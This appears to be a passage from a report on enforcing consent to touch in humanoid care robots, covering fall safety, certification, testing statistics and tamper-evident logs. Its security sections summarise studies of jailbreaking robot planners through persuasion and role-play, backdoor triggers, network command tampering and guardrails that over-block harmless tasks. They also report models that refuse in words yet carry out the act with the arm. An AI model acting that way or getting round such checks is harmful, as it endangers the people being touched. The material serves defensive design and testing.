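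Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, found that current humanoids average 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight. They warn that a falling one could trap a pet, a toddler or an older person. If its centre of mass starts 0.8 metres above the floor, the fall releases

E = mgh = 66 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 520 joules

That is more than 300 times the 1.6 joules a chest absorbs when hit by a 15 kg arm moving at its speed limit. Only part of the energy would reach the person, but even a small part would be far more than 1.6 joules.

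#### Stopping without falling

Prather and Keller describe an alternative in which the robot stays powered and stands nearly still with both feet on the ground. A robot in mid-stride has to take another step to reach that stance, and the step could bring it closer to the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* found that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance software and on where it is in its stride. The paper therefore used the longest measured stopping time and did not claim that the resulting distance was certified.

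One of the main protections in the safety engineers' approach is a stop that works even if the robot's software fails. This protection is weaker in a humanoid, which needs working balance software to stop safely. In Figure's Helix 02, that software is a neural network. Prather and Keller reported that no standard method yet existed for testing whether a robot's balance was reliable enough to count as a safety function.

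ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. It covers only industrial workplaces that restrict public access, so it will not apply to a humanoid in someone's home.

#### Where the robot falls

No balance software can prevent every fall, so engineers also have to plan for falls. Prather and Keller suggest, as an example and not a requirement, that a robot could treat the area within one body height of itself as the space it might fall into. For an average humanoid, that is a circle with a radius of 1.63 metres, shifted in the direction the robot is moving. If someone enters the circle, the robot stops walking and takes a pose from which it would fall away from them.

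A robot that walks a resident to lunch cannot follow this rule, because she is inside the circle the whole way. Falling away from her could also be dangerous, because the robot would either pull her down or let go just as she needs support. An engineer would have to test the robot falling while it holds a person-sized dummy, as well as falling alone.

Makers can also reduce the harm a fall causes. Prather and Keller list soft surfaces, a low centre of gravity and airbags, and found that nearly all humanoids except those from 1X and Clone have hard shells. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, so its fall from the same height would release about 240 joules, which is less than half as much but still dangerous.

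A wide wheeled base such as TIAGo Pro's is safer for steadying or lifting someone, because it stays upright without power. The robot can so stop its wheels and hold its arm still while a carer helps the person let go. It cannot climb stairs, but most care tasks that involve touch take place in a bed, a chair or a bathroom.

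## Whether the rule holds against manipulation, tampering and remote control

Better sensors reduce mistakes and accidents, but they do little against someone who wants the robot to touch a person without permission. At least four kinds of people could try to get around the rule. The owner may want to turn the rule off, a visitor may persuade the robot to ignore it, an intruder may break in through the network, and a remote operator may already be controlling the arm.

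Persuasion doesn't work on a runtime enforcer or motion controller that sits below the AI, because neither processes language. The following table shows what each person could access in a robot that uses these components to enforce its permission rule. The entries are inferences from the design, not test results.

| Person | What is exposed | What still protects the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | The planner, and the program that decides whether the resident said yes | The enforcer, unless a false permission gets into the record, and contact limits |
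| Intruder | The link to a planner in the cloud or, with deeper access, all the robot's software | The enforcer if only the link is compromised, otherwise safety-rated hardware |
| Remote operator | The motion controller, which follows the operator instead of the planner | Contact limits, and the enforcer if the operator's commands pass through it |
| Owner | The settings, the permission record and the machine itself | Whatever the maker has put beyond the owner's reach |

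### Talking a robot into harm

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* reports that by 2024, researchers had shown that people could talk robots run by language models into harmful actions. Many early attempts failed because the resulting plans contained errors and the robot's software couldn't carry them out. But the early studies also found that a model could refuse a request in words and still issue the commands for it, so a robot might say it won't touch someone while grabbing her arm.

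According to the survey, someone who can only speak to a robot has less power over it than someone who knows its software, and may need many attempts to manipulate it. This offers some protection against a passing visitor, but less against a relative who lives with the robot and can keep trying.

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well defences work with a recent model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, using paired harmful and harmless requests for the same scenes. The harms included gripping too hard, moving fast near a face and continuing to close on a trapped hand. Without any attack, the model rejected 88% of the harmful requests across six sets of scenes and accepted 98% of the harmless ones.

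The researchers then tried four published attacks. On 90 scenes divided equally among all the types of harm, the model rejected an average of 52.5% of harmful requests. A written safety instruction raised this to 56.7%, and RoboGuard, which checks plans against formulas, raised it to 65%. The most effective attack succeeded at least 93% of the time whichever defence was in place.

Yeke and colleagues found that RoboGuard sometimes dropped words such as "violently" when it translated a request into robot commands. "Hold her arm" and "hold her arm hard" could therefore become the same command. A force cap in the motion controller would still apply because it doesn't depend on the wording.

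The model only had to respond to a still picture with "okay" or "deny", so the results don't show what a robot would have done. The 18 types of harm include storing someone's biometric data without consent, but not touching someone without consent.

### Six guardrails compared

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guardrails on the same simulated household robot. They used 300 harmful instructions, covering risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and tested each guardrail against five kinds of attack. They also gave the robot 300 harmless tasks to measure how often each guardrail interfered with them.

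The table gives their results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner and guardrails that read only text. "Never stopped" means the guardrail never intervened. Actual harm was less common, partly because the robot often failed to finish what it was told to do.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Harmful requests never stopped | Harmful requests that ended in harm | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
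| None | – | – | 41.9% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | A trained classifier reads the request | 40.3% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | A trained classifier reads the request | 32.1% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| MADRA | Several language models debate the request | 47.9% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | Software checks the plan against formulas | 92.7% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules check each action | 79.9% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
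| RoboSafe | Rules written by a language model check each action | 22.5% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

Every guardrail reduced harm, but none came close to eliminating it. RoboSafe prevented the most harm but also blocked three quarters of the harmless requests. With the other planner, GPT-4o, it cut harm to 5.75% but blocked 91% of harmless requests. Both planners are older than today's leading models, so the exact rates may differ on a new robot.

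Even 5.75% is high if someone can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.75% chance of causing harm, a person who made 12 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.0575)¹² ≈ 0.51

Excessive blocking is also a security problem, because it gives owners a good reason to look for a way to turn the guardrail off. At RoboSafe's rate in the table, someone who makes 20 harmless requests a day, such as asking for a cup of tea, would have about 15 refused.

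RoboSafe also had the advantage of checking its rules against the simulator's own record of the scene, whereas a real robot in a bedroom has to work out the state of the room from imperfect sensors. Its checks took an average of 22.8 seconds per harmless task with GPT-4o, too slow to stop a hand already moving towards someone. Wang and colleagues also point out that guardrails that check individual actions often step in after the robot has carried out part of its plan. With touch, the robot's hand may already have reached the person by then.

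#### Why ordinary movements can add up to harm

A guardrail that reads only text can check the request, the plan or a list of actions, but the text doesn't include the position of the resident's body. Suppose the list is "move the arm forward", "lower the hand" and "close the fingers". Every step is ordinary and none mentions a person, but the robot will either pick up the resident's towel or grab her wrist, depending on which is under its hand.

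Wang and colleagues found that the guardrail performed worse when it was given a camera image. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of harmful requests that EMBGuard never stopped rose from 32% to 65%. The researchers suggest that a picture of a normal-looking room makes a dangerous request seem safer. For touch, it may be better to tell the guardrail how far the robot's hand is from the nearest person and whether that person has agreed.

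Long instructions cause a related problem, because individually safe steps can be dangerous in combination. Taheri and colleagues retested RoboGuard on 97 long instructions, most with one harmful part. They counted an instruction as handled correctly if the robot did everything legitimate in it and nothing harmful. With RoboGuard, the robot handled 16.5% of the instructions correctly and carried out the harmful part of 9.3%. With the researchers' own system, RuleGraph, it handled 83.5% correctly and carried out none of the harmful parts.

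RuleGraph splits an instruction into parts, looks for dangerous combinations and removes as few parts as it can to break them up. It also hides the planner's explanations from the model that judges the plan, so a persuasive explanation cannot get a bad plan approved. This would help enforce touch limits, since a manipulated planner will often give a plausible reason for taking someone's arm.

RuleGraph drops rules that would make a legitimate task impossible. Washing someone is a legitimate task that requires touching them, so the system might drop the rule that forbids touching a resident who has not agreed. A maker would have to prevent RuleGraph from dropping permission rules.

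Taheri and colleagues also tested attackers who could see each defence's internal decisions. RoboGuard's failure rate on 70 purely harmful requests rose from 5.7% to 10%, while RuleGraph still had no failures. This is encouraging, but with only 70 requests, RuleGraph's true failure rate could be as high as about 4%.

### Failures that need no attacker

A robot may also cause harm when nobody is trying to trick it. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five hazardous tasks, first as written requests and then as jobs for a two-armed robot. One task was to stab a doll. The others, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, sounded ordinary but were dangerous because of the objects involved.

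The models refused 73% of the written requests but only 18% to 25% of the same tasks when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of them then directed a real robot's gripper and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but went ahead in every trial with the real arm.

Telling the models what the objects were did not make them refuse more often in simulation. Sun and colleagues conclude that safety training in text does not reliably carry over to physical action. This undermines any plan to enforce a permission rule by writing it into the model's instructions and checking that the model can recite it.

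Some models also failed to recognise what was in front of them. GPT-6 Sol never identified the doll as a doll. A robot that failed to recognise a forearm under a blanket would have no reason to apply a touch rule.

Of 214 safety refusals on the real robot, only 12 came after the task had begun, and in 11 of those the sign of danger was already visible in the first image. The researchers infer that models check for harm at the start and rarely again. Permission to touch can end at any moment, so a separate program has to keep checking that it still holds.

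The study used only one wording for each task and relatively few trials per model, and none of the tasks depended on consent. A model may also refuse more often when it detects a test, so refusal rates in homes could be even lower.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* reports that a robot may respond differently to two commands that mean the same thing, even when no one is trying to deceive it. A resident cannot be expected to remember which wording of "leave my shoulder alone" works.

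#### A long conversation

A resident might tell the robot at breakfast never to touch her left shoulder, then chat with it all day. If that instruction is stored only in the conversation, the planner may no longer follow it by evening. This is an inference, but Taheri and colleagues note that language models become less reliable as tasks grow longer and more complex.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes a robot that keeps a database of commands and outcomes and feeds it back to the planner. A permission record could work similarly, but the enforcer should read it directly so that the resident's refusal remains in force even if the planner no longer has the conversation in memory.

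#### A software update

A maker cannot assume that a robot will remain at least as cautious when an update replaces its planner with a newer model. Among the models Sun and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol refused all the written requests, while the newer GPT-6 Sol refused 76%.

A guardrail's performance may also change with the planner. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, harm with MADRA was 13.4% when GPT-4o was the planner and 24.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Some attacks adapted to the planner, so the guardrail alone may not account for the difference. Still, a maker would be wise to repeat its touch tests after every model change, including changes to a cloud model.

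An enforcer outside the AI does not change when the planner changes. But the maker can also update the enforcer, and an error in that update could disable the rule in every robot at once.

#### A persona that plays along

Some companion robots are built mainly for conversation, and a maker may give one a flirtatious or teasing personality. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* lists role-play among the ways people have made language models ignore their safety training. This suggests that a companion persona could have a similar effect even without an attacker. If the model treats "no, stop" as part of the role-play, the robot may continue with a hug that the person has just refused.

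The enforcer should therefore treat "stop" as withdrawing permission, whatever character the robot is playing. A "yes" spoken in character should not count as permission, and the robot should have to ask again out of character. This would interrupt some games unnecessarily, but the person could agree and carry on.

### An intruder on the network

Many robots are likely to depend on a planner in the cloud, because the largest models need more computing power than a robot can carry. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes research in which an attacker who controls the connection can alter what the robot sends or receives. The planner may correctly send an order to stop, but the robot receives an order to continue. Training the planner to be more careful cannot prevent this, because the attacker changes the order after the planner sends it.

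An enforcer inside the robot can block an intruder's remote command if it would cause a touch without permission. The permission record has to be inside the robot too. If it were in the cloud, the intruder could change it from "refused" to "agreed", and the enforcer would allow the touch. Encrypting and authenticating the connection would help, and the robot should treat a missing or unverifiable record as no permission.

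*Vision-Language-Action Safety* covers attacks that reach the robot through its cameras or training data. Some leave the model behaving normally until a particular object or phrase triggers a hidden behaviour, which a maker could easily miss in testing. Because an enforcer checks each movement regardless of the reason for it, it can block a forbidden touch even if the model has been corrupted.

The survey also describes attacks that make a model freeze and ignore further instructions. If the robot freezes while holding the resident's forearm, a separate program would have to detect that permission has ended and release her safely without relying on the model.

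An intruder who gains full control of the robot's computer is a much greater danger, because they could edit the permission record, switch off the enforcer or replace both. Only protections on separate hardware would still work, such as a circuit that limits torque or an emergency stop button. Those devices could prevent many injuries but not a gentle, unwanted touch.

When researchers report a security flaw in a robot, the maker's advisory should state whether an intruder could have reached the arm, the permission record or the enforcer, as well as whether the cameras were exposed. The usual remedy is a software update, but a home robot may never receive it if the robot is never connected or its maker has closed. A cautiously designed robot would stop initiating touch if a serious flaw remained unfixed.

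### A person at the controls

A remote operator may understand a refusal better than any model does. She can hear hesitation in a voice and recognise that "I suppose so" is reluctant. But she can also ignore a refusal, and her video of the room may be delayed or blurred.

Whether the touch rule binds a remote operator depends on where her commands enter the robot. Spoken instructions to the planner pass through the same checks as anyone else's. But if her hand movements drive the robot's joints directly, they bypass the planner and its guardrails. Even a runtime enforcer can miss these movements if it works by sending tasks to the robot's task manager, as the one built by De Sanctis and colleagues does. The check has to sit at a point that both the AI's and the operator's commands must pass through.

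Makers have said more about when operators may connect than about what they may touch. 1X's Experts must wait for the owner to let them connect, but its product page doesn't specify whether they have to ask before taking someone's arm. The owner's agreement to a session also doesn't mean that a parent, child or guest in the house has agreed to be touched.

The simplest policy would hold operators to the same rule as the robot. An operator could ask for permission through the robot's speaker, but the robot would record the answer from the person's own voice or gesture instead of relying on the operator's word. The person would also need a way to stop the robot that the operator could not override.

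Emergencies complicate this policy. An operator who sees an unconscious resident may need to roll her onto her side, but she cannot consent. The maker could allow a brief exception and record what the operator does, though an operator who intended harm could also claim an emergency.

### An owner who wants the rule off

Some owners will have good reasons to relax the rule. A woman who lives alone and needs help standing up 15 times a day may not want the robot to ask permission each time. Since she is the person being touched, she should be able to give longer-lasting permission for that hold, as long as she can withdraw it at any time.

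The same setting is dangerous if an account holder can use it to remove someone else's protection, as a son might remove his father's. The maker could require the person who will be touched to approve any change that relaxes the rule.

An owner has more power over the robot than any visitor because he physically possesses it. He can keep the robot offline to avoid updates, cover its microphones or pay someone to modify its software. A maker can have the robot check at startup that its enforcer is genuine and refuse to move its arms if the enforcer isn't genuine. This would stop casual tampering, but a skilled and determined owner could eventually replace the computer or the motor controllers.

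Rules against tampering are hard to write. In an example from Taheri and colleagues, RoboGuard produced a rule that stopped a robot from switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not from moving it off its outlet, which also disabled it. Likewise, a ban on deleting the permission record does little good if someone can edit the record or block the microphone that picks up refusals.

### What has to stay out of reach

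An enforcer below the AI can withstand persuasion, a misbehaving model and a compromised cloud link, provided that every command to the arm passes through the enforcer and the planner cannot write to the permission record. It offers no protection against someone who controls it, or when the robot has recorded a false permission.

The program that records permission is a natural target. A visitor who cannot get past the enforcer might still trick the robot into recording a yes the resident never gave. Waiting for her to take the robot's wrist guards against mishearing and would also make a yes harder to fake. The robot could also announce each new permission aloud, so that she can correct it before the robot touches her.

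Exceptions to the consent rule need the same protection as the rule. If the robot may catch a falling person without asking, anyone who can trigger its fall detector can make it take hold of someone without consent. The detector should rely on sensors that the planner cannot alter, and the exception should end once the person is steady.

Making the robot default to "no permission" whenever something goes wrong creates another risk. An intruder who cannot make the robot grab a person might still erase her permission record while the robot is supporting her. The robot therefore has to be able to release her safely even if the network is down and the planner has stopped working.

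## Whether compliance can be tested and certified

People who buy a companion robot cannot see whether its permission record is protected or whether it will let go when told to, so they depend on testers, who need a written requirement to test against. On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed such a requirement, a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. Users would have to actively confirm intimate bodily contact and be able to switch off a robot's emotional mode with a single action. The ministry says that no foreign government or international organisation has a similar standard, according to HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*.

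The proposal is to write a standard, although many reports call it draft rules. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) lists nine standards as projects awaiting approval and invites comments from 3 to 9 December. unwire.hk (2026) also notes that the ministry has published a plan, not a final text or one in force. Each standard would have 18 months for development, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), which cites the news agency RIA Novosti. Even if the ministry approved the project at once, the text might not be ready until mid-2028.

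### What a test would have to define

Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) gives the Chinese wording, which translates as "intimate bodily interaction requires the user's active confirmation". The article defines none of these terms, and reports in English differ on what they cover. KBC's *China seeks to regulate relationships between humans and robots* says users would have to consent before any physical contact. In Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026), the rule applies only to intimate contact that the robot initiates. Global Times adds that users would have to confirm "in advance", which the Chinese sentence doesn't specify.

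A laboratory could pass or fail the same robot depending on how it read each term. The readings below are possibilities, not official interpretations.

| Term | Lenient reading | Strict reading | What a robot could do under the lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intimate" | Sexual contact | Any hug, or any touch on a private part of the body | Wash a resident's chest without asking |
| "Interaction" | Contact that the robot begins | Contact that either begins | Close its arms round someone who has leaned against it |
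| "User" | The account holder | The person touched | Hug a father because his son agreed |
| "Actively confirm" | One tap during set-up | A word or gesture before each touch | Hug someone in December because of a tap in March |

"Intimate" is the hardest term to define because it can refer to the part of the body or to the purpose of the touch. Washing someone's groin is intimate in the first sense, and stroking their cheek is intimate in the second. The standard could divide the body into regions and state which purposes need confirmation in each. The survey in *PrioriTouch* used 37 regions, so this is practical.

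The phrase "actively confirm" seems to rule out treating silence as consent, but a tester would still need to know how long a confirmation lasts and how quickly the robot must respond when someone withdraws it.

The switch for the emotional mode is easier to test, because a tester can press it and time the robot's response. But the standard would have to state whether switching off the mode also ends a hug in progress. Eastern Eye reports that the switch could be physical or digital. If it is only in a phone app, a person in the robot's arms may not be able to reach the phone.

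*Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech are helping to draft the standard. Executives of Unitree and AgiBot are also deputy chairs of the ministry's committee on humanoid standards, according to SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026). These companies know what their sensors can detect, which would help keep the requirements testable, but they also have a commercial interest in the definitions. For example, a promotional clip shows UBTech's U1 holding the viewer's hand, and a strict definition of "intimate" might require the robot to ask first.

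HeadTopics reports that Nancy Dai, who studies human-AI interaction at City University of Hong Kong, praised the consent requirement for covering something that has rarely been part of people's everyday dealings with AI. The same article says guidelines that China's science ministry issued earlier in 2026 advise developers not to optimise for longer use or deeper attachment. An auditor could check a company's training records for such goals, for example a reward for long hugs, which might teach a robot to let go late.

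### What existing standards test

China has six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They are voluntary, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026). Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people and set minimum success rates for various skills. A robot should be able to grasp rigid objects with one arm in at least 90% of attempts, and soft or easily damaged objects in at least 85%. It should extract information with at least 95% accuracy.

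Those thresholds would be far too low for consent. If a resident refused two touches a day and the robot recognised 95% of her refusals, it would touch her against her will about 37 times a year.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a wider plan, which MIIT published in August, to add standards for testing methods, ethical requirements and social impact assessments by 2028. A separate standard on testing methods could supply the procedures that a general rule on "active confirmation" would need.

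#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires makers to prevent dangerous contact and to consider the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. An unexpected hand on the cheek could cause such stress, so an inspector might object to a robot that touches people without warning. But the regulation sets no threshold for stress and, as Haklidir points out, requires no check of consent.

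Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also respond appropriately to people and tell its operators what it is going to do and why. Asking permission starts with a similar explanation, but the regulation defines operators as the people who install, run, clean or repair a machine. A resident whom the robot is washing may count only as an "exposed person", meaning someone in the danger zone, so the robot might have to explain its plans to the nurse but not to the resident.

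Makers can assess most machines themselves, but they need an outside body if a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function. A program that detects people to avoid hitting them would probably qualify. One that recognises refusals might also qualify, depending on whether regulators regard an unwanted but harmless touch as a safety failure.

#### Certification under ISO 13482

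ISO writes standards but does not certify products. A maker that wants a certificate under ISO 13482, the standard for robots that help people, has to go to a testing company. That company reviews the maker's risk assessment, examines the design, and takes measurements such as force, speed and stopping distance.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 lists incorrect decisions by the robot among its hazards. A tester could treat a false permission as one of these, but the standard has no procedure for measuring how often it happens. Neither the EU regulation nor ISO 13482 includes a direct test of permission, so a certified bathing robot may be unlikely to injure a resident but still ignore her when she says no.

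### Ways to test a touch rule

A laboratory can measure how hard a robot strikes at a given speed and angle without involving a person, as Svarny and colleagues did by crashing robot arms into a measuring device. Such a test can't show whether a robot respects permission, because it involves no person who could refuse contact.

A tester could put the same gauge inside a dummy with a loudspeaker. The dummy would say "no" in various recorded voices, including faint and slurred ones, and the robot would fail if the gauge then registered contact. The test would be cheap and repeatable, but it wouldn't cover physical signs of refusal, because the dummy couldn't stiffen or turn away.

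#### Staged scenarios

In a scenario test, testers put the complete robot in a situation they have arranged. Sun and colleagues did this with a real gripper and found that models often used the arm to do what they had refused to do in writing, so a written test alone would have been misleading.

Testers could check a touch rule by having an actor play the resident. She might stay silent, answer "in a minute", say yes and then no, or nod to someone behind the robot. A television could play a voice saying "yes" to see whether the robot takes it as her answer. The testers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as the robot's hand coming within 10 centimetres of her after she refuses.

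Tests of the whole robot check its microphones, cameras and motors as well as its AI, but only in situations that the testers thought of. If the testers publish the full list of situations, a maker can train its robot to pass those and little else. Testers could publish some examples and keep the rest secret.

#### Simulation

Simulation allows many more trials than physical testing. Wang and colleagues used it to compare six guardrails, which would have been slow and dangerous in real kitchens. One of China's six voluntary standards covers a shared simulation platform, which Beijing Daily describes as a virtual examination hall where every company's robot faces the same scenes under the same rules.

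In a simulated test, a programmer decides how the simulated person refuses, so the test shows only whether the robot recognises the refusals the programmer had in mind. The simulator can also supply a perfect record of the scene, as it did for RoboSafe. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for estimating how often they will happen in homes.

#### Model checking

A model checker explores every sequence of events that a simplified design allows. Calinescu and colleagues used one to find the late emergency call in ALMI, the cooking assistant.

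An engineer might describe permission to touch as absent, given or withdrawn, and the robot's hand as away, approaching, touching or releasing. The person may or may not be leaning on the robot, its network may or may not be working, and either the AI or a remote operator may be in control. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. Software will check all of them, including one that a human tester could easily forget, in which a woman leaning on the robot withdraws permission after the network has failed.

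The rule also has to take a form that a robot can physically obey. A formula that requires agreement at every moment of contact fails as soon as she says "stop", because no hand can vanish from her arm. An engineer could replace it with two conditions:

G(touch begins → agreed ∨ falling)

G(withdrawn → F≤t ¬touch)

G means "at all times", ∨ means "or", and F≤t means "at some point within time t". Under the first condition, the robot may not begin touching a person unless the person has agreed or is falling. Under the second, it must let go within time t after the person withdraws permission. A tester can time the release with a stopwatch, but t has to be longer when the person is leaning on the robot.

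If the checker finds no violation, the design obeys both conditions in every case the model includes. The result doesn't show that the finished program matches the design, or that "agreed" is true only when she has agreed.

#### Trials with people

Testing how people refuse a robot's touch requires human participants. In the Cody experiment, 11 participants lay still for a second touch after disliking the first, which a test with a dummy would not have revealed. But the experiment did not test whether Cody would obey a refusal.

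It is difficult to test whether a robot respects a refusal of touch. Participants who are told to refuse are acting, and their refusals are probably clearer than real ones. If the refusals are sincere, a robot that makes a mistake touches someone against their will. To prevent this, researchers could use a mechanical stop to halt the robot's arm a few centimetres short of the skin and count any attempt to go further as a failure.

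Virtual reality avoids the problem because a virtual hand can make the mistake without hurting anyone. Wagmann and colleagues used it to test their mirror display, showing 12 participants a total of 864 approaches, far more than would have been convenient with a real arm. Researchers can use this method to test whether people understand an approaching touch in time to object, but not how they react to a real hand's weight and warmth or whether a real robot would detect their objection.

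### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a maker wants to claim that its robot makes fewer than one unpermitted touch in 10,000 occasions when it has no permission. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a robot failing at the rate p would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

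(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

With p = 1/10,000, n is about 30,000 trials. One failure raises n to about 47,400, and two raise it to about 63,000. A maker has to fix the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand, because continuing to test until the results look good increases the chance of passing by luck.

Each trial must be an occasion when the person refuses or hasn't been asked. If people refuse 10% of requests, collecting 30,000 refusals from ordinary use would take about 300,000 requests. Staging the refusals instead, at two minutes each, would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour days with one robot. That is expensive but feasible for a large company.

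Published studies are much smaller because they were designed for other purposes. The next table shows the strongest claim each number of trials could support if every trial had been an independent test of a refusal and none had failed.

| Study | Number of trials | Strongest possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first touch by Cody | 56 | Fewer than 1 in 19 |
| Sun and colleagues, real gripper | 612 | Fewer than 1 in 204 |
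| De Sanctis and colleagues, combinations given to the enforcer | 750 | Fewer than 1 in 250 |
| Wagmann and colleagues, virtual approaches | 864 | Fewer than 1 in 288 |

#### Why the same people cannot supply all the trials

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but one person's refusals resemble each other. If the robot understands her accent once, it will probably understand it again. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect:

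D = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of trials per person, and r measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of trials by D gives a rough equivalent in independent trials. The figures below assume 30,000 trials without a failure and r = 0.01, which is fairly low.

| People | Trials each | Equivalent independent trials | Claim supported |
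|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 10 | About 27,500 | Fewer than 1 in 9,200 |
| 300 | 100 | About 15,100 | Fewer than 1 in 5,000 |
| 30 | 1,000 | About 2,700 | Fewer than 1 in 900 |

A maker therefore needs to test with many different people who resemble its customers. Testing 30,000 refusals from students would show little about how the robot responds to refusals from people who have had a stroke. To make the same claim separately for that group, the maker would need another 30,000 trials with them.

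Even one ignored refusal in 10,000 may be too many. If each robot received two refusals a day, it would make an unwanted touch about once in 14 years, but a fleet of 100,000 would make about 7,300 a year. China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids of all kinds in 2026, according to Global Times.

Safety engineers rarely prove low failure rates by testing alone. To show by testing that a stop function meets the performance level d limit of one failure per million hours, a tester would need about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years with one robot. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of switches and circuits and from whether one can take over when another fails. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network, so a maker has to estimate the network's error rate from trials.

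The estimate also applies only to people who are not trying to get around the robot's limits. A visitor who has found a phrase that gets around them will use it every time, even if it rarely comes up in random trials.

#### A changed model

The 30,000 trials apply only to the model that the laboratory tested. If the maker installs a new model, the trials no longer support the claim, and the new model may be less cautious, as Sun and colleagues found with GPT-6 Sol. China's life-cycle standard for humanoids already requires retesting after a service company replaces a key part, according to Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026). It would make sense to treat a new model as a key part too.

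Repeating the whole test for every monthly update would be impractical. A maker could first run the new model on recordings from earlier trials, which would catch many new errors within hours. But a robot's movements affect how people respond, so recordings cannot replace live tests.

The maker could also run the new model in customers' robots while the old model still controls the arm, and record when the new one would have touched someone. With 1,000 robots and two refusals a day each, the maker would collect 30,000 refusals in 15 days. This test would still miss cases that both models misread, and customers would have to agree to take part.

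Keeping the enforcer separate from the AI reduces the amount of retesting. If an update changes only the planner, the maker doesn't have to repeat every test of the enforcer, but it does have to retest whatever component determines whether someone has consented.

### Checks after sale

No laboratory will anticipate everything that happens in 100,000 homes, so makers also need a record of what their robots do there. A useful log would list each request, answer and contact, with the versions of the software in use and whether the AI or an operator was in control. An invented extract might look like this:

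| Time | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Request | Wash upper back |
| 14:02:14 | Answer | Spoken yes |
| 14:02:31 | Contact begins | Upper back, 3 N |
| 14:04:05 | Withdrawal | Spoken "stop" |
| 14:04:06 | Contact ends | Hand released |

An auditor can use this list to verify that permission came before contact, that the hand stayed on the upper back and that it withdrew within a second. Software could run these checks on millions of entries and compare the list with torque readings from the joints. If the readings showed a contact without a matching permission, they would reveal a violation, even if the planner had recorded nothing.

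#### Making the log hard to alter

A maker accused of an unwanted touch would have a reason to edit the log. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if someone alters a single character. Each log entry eₙ receives a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If somebody changes the 14:04:05 entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. A person who controls the robot could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, so the robot should regularly send its latest fingerprint to an outside organization. That fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the touches, but it makes later changes to the log up to that point detectable.

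The chain protects the robot's log entries from alteration, whether or not they are accurate. If the robot mistakes "not now" for "now", the log will keep a record of permission that the person never gave. The log will also omit any spoken request to stop that the microphones miss. Residents and carers therefore need a way to report unwanted touch without relying on the log.

#### Incident reports and outside audit

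An investigator first has to know which robot was involved. Stan reports that the Chinese proposal would give each robot a tamper-proof identifier, so that authorities could trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible. A registration platform already exists, and Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* mentions plans for robot "ID cards". Xinhua reports that by June 2026 the platform had given 29-character codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies.

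An identifier does not show what the robot did. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the ministry's humanoid standards committee, told Xinhua that without trustworthy real-time data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect. Another of the nine proposed standards covers data recording and could require the touch log that the ethics standard needs.

Reporting rules would also have to define incidents broadly. If makers reported only injuries, a robot that strokes people's faces against their will could have no reported incidents. A better rule would cover every contact without permission, every late release and every complaint of unwanted touch. It would also require makers to report the number of requests, because incident counts alone would make a company with few robots look safer than one with many.

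An outside auditor should choose which logs to inspect, and should buy some robots in shops so that the maker cannot supply specially prepared ones. The auditor could then repeat some of the original tests and check that these robots run the software version that passed.

### The cost of recording intimate moments

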